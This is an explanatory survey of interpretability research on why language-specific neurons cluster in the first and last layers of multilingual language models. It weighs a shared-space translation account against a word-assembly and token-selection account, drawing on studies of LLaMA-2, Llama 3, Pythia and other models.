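# Why language-specific neurons cluster in the first and last layers: word assembly and output-token selection as explanations

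## Language neurons and where they are found

A multilingual language model is a neural network that has learned from text in many languages to predict how a text continues. It contains hundreds of thousands or even millions of units called neurons. Some of these, called language neurons, switch on mostly for one language, such as French, and hardly ever for another, such as Vietnamese. In 2024, two groups, one at Renmin University of China and Microsoft Research Asia and the other at the University of Tokyo, found that language neurons cluster in the network's first few and last few layers. Researchers agree more about this finding than about the reason for it.

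### From a sentence to a prediction

This example uses the Chinese sentence "人工智能是计算机科学、心理学、哲学等学科融合的交叉学科。" ("Artificial intelligence is an interdisciplinary field that combines computer science, psychology, philosophy and other disciplines.") The model is LLaMA-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and which the Renmin group used for most of its counting.

The model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list (the vocabulary). A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a single character or a single byte. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and uses the same tokenizer as the first LLaMA. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (Cui, Yang and Yao, 2023) shows this tokenizer turning a 28-character Chinese sentence into 35 tokens. Most of the characters have their own token.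 Three of them (哲, 融 and 叉) do not, so the tokenizer splits each into three bytes, the units in which computers store text, and uses one token per byte. One extra token marks the beginning.

The word 哲学, "philosophy", enters the model as four tokens: the bytes E5, 93 and B2, and the character 学. The bytes mean nothing by themselves. E5, for example, is also the first byte of 叉, an unrelated character later in the same sentence. The character 学, roughly "study", is not much more informative, since it appears five times in the sentence, in the words for science, psychology, philosophy and (twice) discipline.

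Fragmentation, the number of tokens a tokenizer needs for a word or sentence, differs greatly between languages, and larger vocabularies have not eliminated these differences. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, ran the same texts in 111 languages through the tokenizer of Qwen3, a much newer model family from Alibaba. Hindi needed over four times as many tokens as English. Odia, a language of eastern India, needed about ten times as many, for texts with a similar number of characters. Text in Latin letters tends to be less fragmented, but the name Layla is still split into L, ay and la.

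After the tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, the model looks up each token's row in the embedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. That row is the token's starting vector, and in LLaMA-2 70B it is 8,192 numbers long. All five copies of 学 therefore start with the same vector. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream, and the model's 80 layers change it only by adding to it.

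Each layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which carries information between positions, always from earlier ones to later ones. This is the only way for the vector at 学 to take in anything about the three bytes before it. The second comes from the feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each position separately:

x ← x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x ← x + MLP(x)

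After the last layer, a model in the LLaMA-2 family multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which again has one row per token (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024, *Do Llamas Work in English?*). This gives each token a score, called its logit. A token's probability of coming next is proportional to e raised to its logit. The model makes such a prediction at every position, including in the middle of words. At the byte E5 in 哲学, the correct next token is the byte 93, and at B2 it is 学.

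### What a neuron does

Neurons, in the sense that matters here, are the hidden units of the MLP. Each one has an input vector and an output vector. The model takes the dot product of the input vector with the residual stream and passes it through a simple non-linear function, and the resulting number is the neuron's activation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole block as a sum over its neurons:

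MLP(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … 

where nᵤ is the activation of neuron u and wᵤ its output vector. The input decides how strongly a neuron fires, while the direction in which it then writes is fixed once training ends.

That makes part of a neuron's effect easy to calculate. The residual stream is a sum, and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so multiplying the neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens' logits the neuron directly raises or lowers, ignoring a rescaling step just before the unembedding. The rest of its effect comes through later layers that use its output.

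Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, identified a German neuron in Pythia 70M, a very small model, and tested its effect on the model's predictions. They measured how well each neuron's activation alone could separate German from English in the proceedings of the European Parliament. The best, neuron 669 of layer 3, reached an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. When they fixed its activation at its average on English text, the model's loss on German text rose by more than 10%. The neuron's output vector, multiplied by the unembedding, strongly raised the logits of frequent German tokens and barely changed those of frequent English ones. But much of the increase in loss was indirect, because later neurons that continue common German three-token sequences had come to depend on this one.

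The same experiment showed that a neuron can track a language very well and still have little effect on the loss. During training, 229 neurons came to distinguish German from English with F1 scores above 0.85, but switching off most of them made no noticeable difference to the loss.

### Picking out language neurons

LLaMA-2 70B has about 2.29 million neurons, too many to inspect one at a time. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo et al., 2024) introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE), the measure that most later work has adopted or disputed.

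The procedure starts with 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language. For LLaMA-2 there were seven: English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. For every neuron and every language k, they record the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero. Call this firing rate pₖ. They divide each rate by the sum of the neuron's rates over all languages, which gives shares p′ₖ that add up to one, and then take the entropy of those shares:

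LAPE = −Σₖ p′ₖ ln p′ₖ

Entropy is high when the shares are even and low when one or two languages account for nearly all of the total. Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of the tokens in one language and on 5% in each of three others. These rates sum to 0.75, so the shares are 0.80 for the first language and 0.067 for each of the others, and the entropy is about 0.72 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A neuron that fired equally often in all four languages would have the maximum entropy, ln 4, or about 1.39. One that fired on 60% of tokens in two of the languages and 5% in the other two would have an entropy of about 0.96.

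Because of the division, LAPE doesn't reflect how often a neuron fires overall. Rates of 0.012, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001 also give 0.72, though a neuron with those rates almost never fires. Tang and colleagues therefore select neurons that are in the lowest 1% of LAPE scores and also have a firing rate in at least one language above the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model. In LLaMA-2 70B that threshold was 0.515, so a neuron had to fire on more than 51.5% of some language's tokens. The neuron in the earlier example would pass this threshold.

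To pass this filter, a neuron must respond to something present in more than half of a language's tokens. A neuron that responds to a single Chinese word fires far too rarely to pass, even if it fires only on Chinese text.

Tang and colleagues' measure depends only on whether an activation is positive, not on how large it is. In LLaMA's variant of the MLP, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, and the measure uses only one of them, the gate. A neuron that "fires" by this definition can still subtract its output vector, because the other number may be negative.

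*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies LAPE in its original form, but other recent work criticizes the method. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full distributions of activations, including negative values, and picks neurons whose removal does up to 4.9 times as much damage to the target language per neuron. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) object to the whole approach, arguing that a neuron can respond preferentially to a language without being needed for it.

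Their objection is sound for individual neurons, and the German neurons in Pythia already supported it. But the neurons that LAPE selects do matter as a group. When Tang and colleagues set the Chinese ones in LLaMA-2 70B to zero, GPT-4's rating of the model's answers in Chinese fell from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10. Switching off randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 4.18.

In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) measured how well each neuron detects a given language. They took 500 texts in each of six languages, averaged a neuron's output over the tokens of each text, and ranked all 3,000 texts by that average. If all the French texts rank highest, the neuron has an average precision of 1 for French. A neuron whose output is unrelated to language scores about 0.17, the share of texts that are French. For each language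 they kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest, since a neuron whose output is low only for French also distinguishes French from the other languages. They left out the embedding and output matrices because these are obviously language-specific, with rows that stand for characters and pieces of words, most of which belong to some languages and not others.

They also define "neurons" more broadly, counting 1.36 million in LLaMA-2 7B where Tang and colleagues count about 352,000. Counting every output of every weight matrix in a layer, including the attention matrices, gives the larger total. The two studies therefore agree on the general location of language-specific activity, but this is not a replication on the same set of units.

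### The pattern

They do agree, broadly. In the models that Kojima and colleagues tested, from the XGLM, BLOOM and LLaMA-2 families, most of the highest- and lowest-scoring neurons lay in the first and last few layers, while neurons with middling scores lay mainly in the middle. Tang and colleagues describe a skewed U. Their layer-by-layer counts for LLaMA-2 70B, added up over the seven languages, look like this:

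| Layer | Language neurons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 795 |
| 2 | 6,884 |
| 3 | 26 |
| 4 | 543 |
| 5 to 47 | about 100 each |
| 48 | about 420 |
| 60 | 762 |
| 70 | 366 |
| 77 | 1,364 |
| 78 | 1,526 |
| 79 | 1,878 |
| 80 | 1,813 |

Tang and colleagues found by far the most language neurons in layer 2, approximately 7,000, compared with about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47 and over 1,000 in each of the last four. Layer 2's total of 6,884 counts a neuron once for every language it belongs to, so the number of distinct neurons is lower. Counted this way, the whole model's roughly 23,000 distinct language neurons make some 34,500 entries. If neurons in layer 2 are shared between languages about as often as average, the layer has around 4,600 distinct language neurons, still roughly a sixth of all its neurons.

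"First and last layers" is also a simplification of these numbers. Nearly all of the early cluster is in a single layer, which isn't the first, and layer 3 has almost no language neurons. The later rise begins well before the final layers, with a jump at layer 48 and a broad hump around layer 60, followed by a dip and then a steep climb over the final layers. An explanation that covers only the first and last few layers doesn't account for the hump.

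The early cluster does not appear in every model. Tang and colleagues' own counts for BLOOM 7B show none, and *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) finds language neurons mainly in the final layers of models trained to follow instructions.

The middle layers still carry information about the language, even though they have few language neurons. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, averaged the residual stream over whole sentences in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. In layer 8, as in layers 1 and 16, at least 98% of the Portuguese and Spanish sentences lay closest to the average for their own language. The residual stream can carry this information, spread over many directions, without any neuron in those layers being devoted to it. The neuron counts show where the network has units that specialise by language, and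 it is the location of these units that needs explaining.

There are two main candidate explanations for why language neurons cluster in the first and last layers. According to the translation account, early language neurons help map each language into a space of meaning shared by all the languages, and late ones help map the result back into the language of the text. According to the vocabulary account, early language neurons mainly reassemble words that were split into tokens, and late ones mainly raise the logits of the target language's tokens.

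## The view that edge layers translate into and out of a shared space

About 90% of LLaMA-2's training text was English and 0.13% was Chinese, yet the model can complete sentences in Chinese. The translation account explains both this ability and the position of the language neurons. A model that had to learn every fact separately in every language would know little in the rare ones. If a model instead converts all its languages into one internal form, it can learn most things once, from whichever language supplies the most text. Only the conversion then needs language-specific neurons, and those belong in the first few and last few layers (the edge layers).

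### How "flower" becomes 花

Wendler and colleagues looked for this internal form in LLaMA-2 with the logit lens, which takes the unembedding matrix that the model uses only after its last layer and applies it to the vector after any earlier layer. This works because the vectors have the same length, and it shows which tokens would score highest if the model stopped at that layer.

To identify a language this way, they needed answers that belong to only one language, unlike the token "an", which is common in English, French and German. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in LLaMA-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. One task showed the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word to translate, such as "fleur" (花, "flower"). Another task required the model to repeat a Chinese word, and a third to fill in the missing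 word in a sentence.

In LLaMA-2 70B, translation into Chinese went through three phases. In layers 1 to 40, the logit lens gave nearly equal probabilities to all 32,000 tokens. In layers 41 to 70, the English word was more probable than the Chinese one, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word became more probable only in layers 71 to 80. Wendler and colleagues also measured how closely the model's intermediate vectors align with the unembedding's rows, relative to how closely those rows align with each other. This figure stayed around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30%. So for most of the model's depth, the vector mainly holds information that has no direct effect on the next token. The researchers concluded that the middle layers work with concepts rather than English words, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. The last phase turns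 the concept into a word in the required language.

This supports the late half of the translation account but gives much weaker support to the early half, because the logit lens only detects what the model is about to write, and it detects almost nothing in the first 40 layers. Wendler and colleagues' explanation of those layers is interpretation, and it isn't purely about translation. They suggest that the first phase deals with tokenization, for instance by combining a token with earlier tokens of the same word, and then builds larger units of meaning. The vocabulary account assigns the first of these jobs to early language neurons.

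Tokenization may also affect the detour through English. In the repetition task, the probability of the Chinese word rose together with that of the English word or faster, while in other languages English still came first. All of the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the detour is shorter when the model has a single token for the word.

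The three phases also don't explain part of the neuron count. In this same model, the number of language neurons has a local peak around layer 60, which is in the English phase, ten layers before Chinese becomes dominant.

### Switching off one stage at a time

In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a version of this account in which a model first converts a question into English to understand it, then solves the task in English, and finally answers in the original language. They attribute the reasoning in the middle stage to attention, while the feed-forward blocks supply knowledge, some of it stored in other languages. They tested each stage by switching neurons off.

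They define a neuron's importance for a text c as the change in its layer's output when the neuron is missing:

Imp(N | c) = ‖T₋ₙ(h) − T(h)‖₂

Here h stands for the vectors that enter the layer, T(h) for those that leave it, and T₋ₙ for the same layer with neuron N set to zero. The double bars denote the length of the difference. A neuron counts as specific to French if its importance reaches a fixed threshold on every text in a French collection. "Neuron" here means any row or column of a weight matrix, including those in attention.

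Language-specific neurons matter a great deal as a group. Zhao and colleagues switched them off in Vicuna 7B, a version of LLaMA-2 fine-tuned for conversation, where they made up about 0.13% of all neurons. The model's average score for summaries in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian fell from 26.6 to 0.37. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons left the score at 26.7.

Zhao and colleagues tested the early stage with reading comprehension. When they switched off the language-specific neurons in Vicuna's first eight layers, average accuracy in German, Chinese and Spanish fell from 53.9% to 46.0%, while accuracy in English fell only from 57.5% to 56.5%. The results for Mistral 7B were similar. When they instead switched off the neurons in Vicuna's middle layers, English accuracy fell about as much as accuracy in the other languages, which they took as a sign that all of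 the languages depend on English in those layers.

The early result is real but ambiguous, because a model that couldn't reassemble German words from their tokens would also do badly on questions about a German text. The choice of eight layers matters too, because Zhao and colleagues tried the first four, six and eight and kept the setting that hurt Chinese most and English least. In Vicuna, Chinese accuracy fell by 1.6 points with four layers, 0.4 with six and 10.6 with eight. German, which played no part in that choice, also lost almost ten points, though Spanish lost only about three. But nearly all the damage to Chinese appeared once layers 7 and 8 were included, so it's hard to attribute to the very first layers.

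The evidence for the late stage is weaker. Switching off the language-specific neurons in the last two layers of Vicuna, or the last three of Mistral, lowered the non-English summary scores by only 1 to 1.5 points. If those layers translate out of the shared space, the neurons that Zhao and colleagues identified there are responsible for little of the translation.

Their selection rule also doesn't exclude neurons that may be just as important for every English text as for every French one. Zhao and colleagues checked this on a reasoning test with Mistral. Switching off language-specific neurons everywhere except in the attention of the middle layers lowered the non-English average from 26.3% to 18.3%. When they left on the neurons that were also on the English list, the average still fell to 20.2%, so the overlap accounts for only a small part of the drop. However, their count doesn't reproduce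 the clustering in the first and last layers. Language-specific neurons become rarer in the middle layers of Mistral's attention, but their number stays about level across layers in the feed-forward blocks, where most other studies count neurons.

### The mirror image

Tang and colleagues make the most direct connection between translation and the neuron counts. They gave LLaMA-2 70B the same questions in several languages, took one vector per question from each layer, and measured how similar the vectors were for translations of the same question. Similarity rose quickly in the first layers, peaked, and then gradually fell to a low value. This pattern is the reverse of the U-shaped count of language neurons. Tang and colleagues inferred that the model needs language neurons wherever it moves text into or out of a shared space.

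Their counts by language also fit this view. English had only 836 language neurons, while each of the other six languages had about 5,000 to 6,200. This difference would make sense if the shared space is close to English, because English would need little translation.

Still, two curves that each bend once in the middle can mirror each other for many reasons. A Chinese question and its French translation share hardly any tokens, so their vectors will start far apart. Any processing that replaces information about spelling with information about meaning will bring them closer, including reassembling words. Word reassembly would also explain the low English count, because English words are split into fewer tokens. Tang and colleagues also compared only translations with each other, so a layer in which all sentences have similar vectors, whatever they mean, would score just as high.

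Their explanation for the last layers hardly conflicts with the vocabulary account, because they describe the work there as "vocabulary mapping", in which the model projects meaning onto the tokens of each language.

### Transfer neurons

A correlation between layers can't show that particular neurons move a sentence into the shared space. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) looked for neurons that do. They call a neuron a transfer neuron if what it adds to the residual stream regularly moves sentences towards that space.

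They took the residual stream at the last token of each sentence in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, which have 32 layers each. In a two-dimensional projection of these vectors, the languages formed separate groups in the first layers, moved closer together in the middle layers and separated again in the last ones. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, while Japanese and Korean never completely merged with it.

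To find the neurons responsible, Tezuka and Inoue calculated two averages, or centroids, for each layer and language. The language's own centroid is the average vector of its sentences. The shared centroid is the average over pairs of translations, one English and one in the other language. They then scored each neuron u by how much its addition turns the residual stream towards a centroid C:

Score(u) = average over sentences of [cos(x + nᵤwᵤ, C) − cos(x, C)]

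Here x is the residual stream just before the layer's MLP, and nᵤwᵤ is what the neuron adds to it. The cosine, cos, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a two-dimensional example, if x were (3, 4) and the centroid pointed along (1, 0), their cosine would be 0.60. A neuron that added (1, 0) would change x to (4, 4) and raise the cosine to 0.71, so this sentence would contribute 0.11 to the neuron's score.

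For each language, Tezuka and Inoue selected 1,000 early and 1,000 late transfer neurons. The early ones (Type-1 in the paper) are the neurons in layers 1 to 20 that scored highest for the shared centroid. The late ones (Type-2) are those in layers 21 to 32 that scored highest for the language's own centroid. The early neurons were mainly in the first layers and around the middle, and the late ones were mostly in the last layer.

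Tezuka and Inoue's main experiment switched off the 1,000 early transfer neurons, about 0.2% of all neurons in the model. It improves on Tang and colleagues' comparison by using unrelated sentences as well as translations. In the intact model, an English sentence was clearly more similar to its translation than to an unrelated sentence, especially in the middle layers. With the early transfer neurons off, this difference shrank sharply, although more of it remained for Dutch and Italian. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. They selected the neurons using one set of sentences and tested them on another, so the result isn't an accident of the selection.

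They also tested factual question answering, using questions that Llama 3 8B had originally answered at least fairly well:

| Llama 3 8B | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language selectivity, early transfer neurons | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Language selectivity, late transfer neurons | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Answer score (F1), intact model | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
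| Change with early transfer neurons off | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Change with random neurons off | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

### What the scores leave open

The first two rows of the table give the correlation ratio, the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that depends on whether the sentence is in the given language. It runs from 0 to 1, and Tezuka and Inoue count values from 0.1 up as a correlation. For Dutch, Italian and Korean, the early transfer neurons are below 0.1. These neurons are also largely the same across the three languages. Of all the early transfer neurons found for Dutch or Italian, 75% were found for both.

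Tezuka and Inoue answer that all languages move toward the same shared space, so the neurons that push them there need not be specific to one language. Japanese is an exception, as their theory would predict, because it starts furthest from English. This defence of transfer neurons is coherent, but it makes them much less useful for explaining early language neurons, which are selective by definition. Tezuka and Inoue suggest that some of the language neurons in earlier studies correspond to their late transfer neurons.

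Another problem with unselective neurons is that adding the same vector to a Dutch sentence and its English translation doesn't change the difference between them. To bring translations together, a neuron has to respond either to the language or to the content. Neurons that respond to the same content in any language would fit these results well, because they would be weakly selective and overlap heavily between languages, and switching them off would make translations less alike. But they would be neurons for meaning rather than for a particular language.

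The score can't distinguish between these possibilities. The shared centroid of a layer is an average of the vectors after that layer, so a neuron that just contributes to the layer's usual work will tend to move sentence vectors towards that centroid. Tezuka and Inoue had good reason to use a separate centroid for each layer, since the average English vector follows a curved path through the model and a single target would miss many of the steps. Their switching-off experiment is also evidence regardless of how they found the neurons.

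That experiment severely disrupted Llama 3 8B, though. With the early transfer neurons off, the average vector at layer 20 was almost at right angles to its usual direction, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.06, and the model wrote gibberish. Switching off the neurons selected for a different language had about the same effect. A model in that state can't distinguish translations from unrelated sentences, but it can't do most other things either. The random neurons are not an adequate control, because the score favours neurons with large outputs and random ones mostly have small outputs. The better evidence comes from Mistral and Aya, where the average vectors kept a cosine of at least 0.83 with their usual direction and Tezuka and Inoue report the same loss of similarity between translations.

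The question-answering results also fit the theory poorly. Performance fell far more in Dutch and Italian than in Japanese and Korean, and in Mistral, too, it fell most in Italian and least in Korean. If early transfer neurons move a language into an English-centred space, the effect should be largest for the languages furthest from English. Tezuka and Inoue could reply that Japanese and Korean never fully reach the shared space, so the model may depend less on it when answering in them. That would fit the results, but it would also mean that a model can answer questions without completing the translation.

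Tezuka and Inoue partly fixed the position of the two types in advance. They searched for early transfer neurons only in layers 1 to 20 and for late ones only in layers 21 to 32, so they could not have found either type at the other end. They did, however, base the boundary on a separate measurement of where translations are most distinct from unrelated sentences. The neurons could have been anywhere within each range, so the search ranges do not explain why the late ones are concentrated in the last layer. Scoring all 32 layers against both centroids would show whether the division holds.

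Translation is hardest to distinguish from token selection in the last layer. The unembedding comes right after this layer, so the average vector for Japanese sentences should favour tokens that are likely in Japanese text, and a neuron that moves the residual stream towards that average may only be raising those tokens' logits. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) has the same ambiguity, because it attributes the change of language to a small number of dimensions that control the passage from a shared space to "language-specific token spaces".

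Tezuka and Inoue's best reply comes from switching off the late transfer neurons. Llama 3 8B then often produced gibberish, but sometimes gave a coherent and relevant answer in the wrong language. Across the three models, the replacement tended to be a related or nearby language, such as English for Italian or Chinese for Japanese. So the content can survive a change of language, as it should if the model holds meaning in a shared form. But this doesn't settle what the late neurons do, because lowering the logits of Japanese tokens would also leave the content intact and lead the model to output the next most likely tokens, perhaps Chinese ones.

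### A shared space need not be English

The translation account makes two claims, supported by different evidence. The weaker claim is that languages share a space in the middle layers, and the stronger is that this space is English. Zhao and colleagues describe the middle stage as English, and Tezuka and Inoue build English into their shared centroid. Wendler and colleagues more cautiously describe concepts biased towards English. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) describes a space of latent features that the first half of the layers reads into and the second half writes from. In its experiments, the attention heads that mattered most for correct translation also strongly affected whether the model produced grammatical text in a single language.

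English seems to dominate the middle layers because of the training data. Zhao and colleagues found that in Chinese LLaMA, a LLaMA model with extensive further training on Chinese, Chinese dominates the middle layers whatever the language of the question. Tang and colleagues shifted each language's vectors so that their average matched that of a chosen target language, then compared translations again. In LLaMA-2, the match was clearly best with English as the target. In BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, several languages worked well as targets, including Chinese.

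Some of the English may also be an artifact of the logit lens. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same internal vectors. The first was the ordinary logit lens. The second, the tuned lens, adds a correction trained for each layer to predict the model's final vector. The third estimates which language's region of the space a vector lies in, without using tokens. The ordinary logit lens showed the most English, while the other two gave more weight to the languages of the task. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because its training could hide an English stage, but that objection doesn't apply to the third method. Bayazit and colleagues caution that there is no known correct answer to check any of the methods against.

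Even by the logit lens, the English stage is weaker in models with better multilingual abilities. English was a strong competitor in LLaMA-2 7B, weaker in Aya-23 8B, and weakest in Apertus 8B. By the third method, OLMo-2 7B, a model trained mostly on English, is an exception to the shared space, because the languages stayed separate through nearly all its layers.

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used activation patching to separate English from content. This technique copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another to see what changes. *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* had used it to look for Wendler and colleagues' concept space in LLaMA-2. For each sentence, Qian and Scherrer paired a translation that the model did well with one that it did badly, where the source or target language was different. They then copied the vector at the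 last position of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time.

In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying the vector from layer 16 was enough to make the failing run answer in English when the successful translation was into English. The vector had the same effect whether it came from the same sentence or an unrelated one, so it carried the choice of English but nothing about the content. From layer 17 on, the result began to depend on whether the vector came from the same sentence. In a separate reading-comprehension test, copying from the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying from another question left accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing. Qian and Scherrer found the same order, with language before content, in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, though the steps were less distinct in Llama.

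English looks more like a default output language that later layers can override than a language the models first answer in and then translate from. If they did translate from English, one would expect the English and the content to arrive together. Other target languages emerged later, around layer 24 in Gemma, but the evidence for this is weaker. Copying the vector replaced Khmer with Chinese in 44% of cases and Ukrainian with Russian in only 8%. The method also can't show how the early layers process a sentence, since it changes only the last position of the prompt, and copying from layers before 15 had almost no effect.

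Across the three models, the specific target language emerged between 71% and 88% of the way through the layers. The hump of language neurons in LLaMA-2 70B falls within that range, at around layer 60 of 80 (75%). This may be a coincidence, because the models are different, but those neurons might help determine which language comes next, well before the last layers select its tokens.

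## The view that edge layers assemble words and choose output tokens

Even an English-only model has to join input tokens into words and choose the right output tokens. If the first and last layers do this work in every model, then in a multilingual model they will do it with Chinese tokens in Chinese text and French tokens in French text. The neurons involved could then look language-specific without translating anything. This is the core of the vocabulary account, which began with research that wasn't about multilingual models.

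### Neurons for "Trending" and "stragglers"

In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic tried to make neurons easier to understand, since many neurons in ordinary language models respond to several unrelated things. They replaced the MLP's non-linear function with one in which strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones, so activations of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. Evaluators then spent a minute or two on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. They found a plausible rule for about 60% of the new neurons and 35% of the ordinary ones, but for only 42% and 33% in the largest models, which had 64 layers.

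These models let Elhage and colleagues see what neurons at different depths respond to. Many early neurons responded to words made of several tokens. One fired at "ing" in "Trending", which the tokenizer splits into "Trend" and "ing". Elhage and colleagues called this de-tokenization, meaning that the early layers turn an arbitrary string of tokens into something that stands for a word. Some late neurons did the reverse, working like extra entries in the output vocabulary. One in the last layer fired at the token "st" and made "rag" more likely to come next, which helps the model write "stragglers" as "st", "rag" and "glers". Another fired at "n" and made "app" more likely, as in "nappies".

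Elhage and colleagues' finding about the word "die" fits this view less well. They found three early neurons for it, one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none fired at "die" in English text. The word is spelled the same in all four languages, so the neurons must also depend on the language of the surrounding text. They counted this as de-tokenization, because the neurons turn an ambiguous token into a particular word. But a translator would also have to start by working out what a token means in a given language.

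Elhage and colleagues called this picture "very preliminary". They chose the examples by hand from the inputs that made each neuron fire most strongly, and later warned that such inputs reveal little about what a neuron does when it fires weakly.

### Four stages of inference

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, looked for a similar division of labour in ordinary models. They studied 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used a million tokens of text from the Pile, a mostly English collection.

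In each test of their main experiment, on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, they either deleted one layer, so that the residual stream passed by unchanged, or swapped two neighbouring layers. Overall, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Swapping did less harm than deleting, and neither did much harm in the middle layers. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading them thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models but little effect in GPT-2. Benchmark scores for all 16 models followed the same general pattern.

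Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements to hypothesize that inference has four stages, the first of which is detokenization. In early layers, attention goes mostly to the few preceding tokens, and it spreads out with depth. They found an attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that seems to join tokens into words. At the last token of a four-token word such as "circumnavigate", the head attends most to the word's first token, which it doesn't do when the four tokens are unrelated.

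In the next stage, feature engineering, the model works out what the words mean in context. Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors from each layer to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked around the middle layers but never got far above 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The logit lens still showed no clear prediction for the next token at this depth, so the model had information about meaning that it wasn't yet using to choose a token.

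From about the midpoint, prediction ensembling turns this information into candidates for the next token. The evidence is a count of prediction neurons, which Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) had described in detail in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. A prediction neuron's direct effect is to strongly raise the logits of a few tokens while barely changing the rest, whereas a suppression neuron strongly lowers the logits of a few. One suppression neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found lowers the logits of numbers from 1700 to 2050 when they could be years. Lad and colleagues found that prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the models they studied. Many of these neurons seem to contribute to the same prediction. In GPT-2 XL, classifiers that used several of them predicted whether the next token would end in "-ing" better than any single neuron did,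 and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction.

In the last tenth or so of the layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons. Lad and colleagues call this stage residual sharpening, because the model seems to be removing unlikely candidates. In all 16 models, the MLPs' outputs also grow to their largest size in the final layers. Running a block of five late layers twice made a model's predictions more confident, and repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth improved benchmark scores.

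The evidence is better for the late stages than for detokenization. A model fails without its first layer, which shows that the layer is essential but not that it assembles words. Lad and colleagues explain the failure by treating the first layer as an extension of the embedding that converts each token's starting vector into a form the other layers can use. They place word assembly just after it. The boundary is probably less sharp, since Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found attention heads in GPT-2's first layer that favour token pairs such as Liber and tarian.

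Lad and colleagues didn't separately test any language other than English, although the Qwen and Llama models can handle several. The only foreign word among their published examples is the French "parfaitement" ("perfectly"), one of the words they used to study the word-joining head. Their results show that edge layers do special work even when there is nothing to translate, but not that this work produces language neurons.

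### From words to language neurons

Getting from one to the other takes an argument with three steps:

1. In any language, early layers join tokens into words and late layers choose the tokens to write.
2. Different languages use largely different tokens.
3. Neurons that do this work will therefore fire mainly for one language, even if the model translates nothing.

Kojima and colleagues left the embedding and output matrices out of their search for much the same reason. Under the vocabulary account, that reasoning also applies to the layers next to those matrices.

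An example from Tang and colleagues fits the argument well. They switched off the neurons specific to Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, in LLaMA-2 70B and asked it in Chinese to describe standing on the summit of Mount Everest. The first sentence of its answer matched the unmodified model's word for word, but was in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. English phrases followed, and later the name of the mountain had Latin letters in place of two of its characters. The model kept the meaning and, in the first sentence, the language, but lost some of its usual tokens. This is a single answer, so it can only illustrate the idea.

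The claim that edge layers join tokens into words and choose output tokens in every language has some direct support. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They then trained a replacement for the MLPs, with units called features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Features were most language-specific in the early and late layers, which matches the neuron counts. The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, even though its training text was balanced across the five languages, and the layers up to layer 3 reassembled them.

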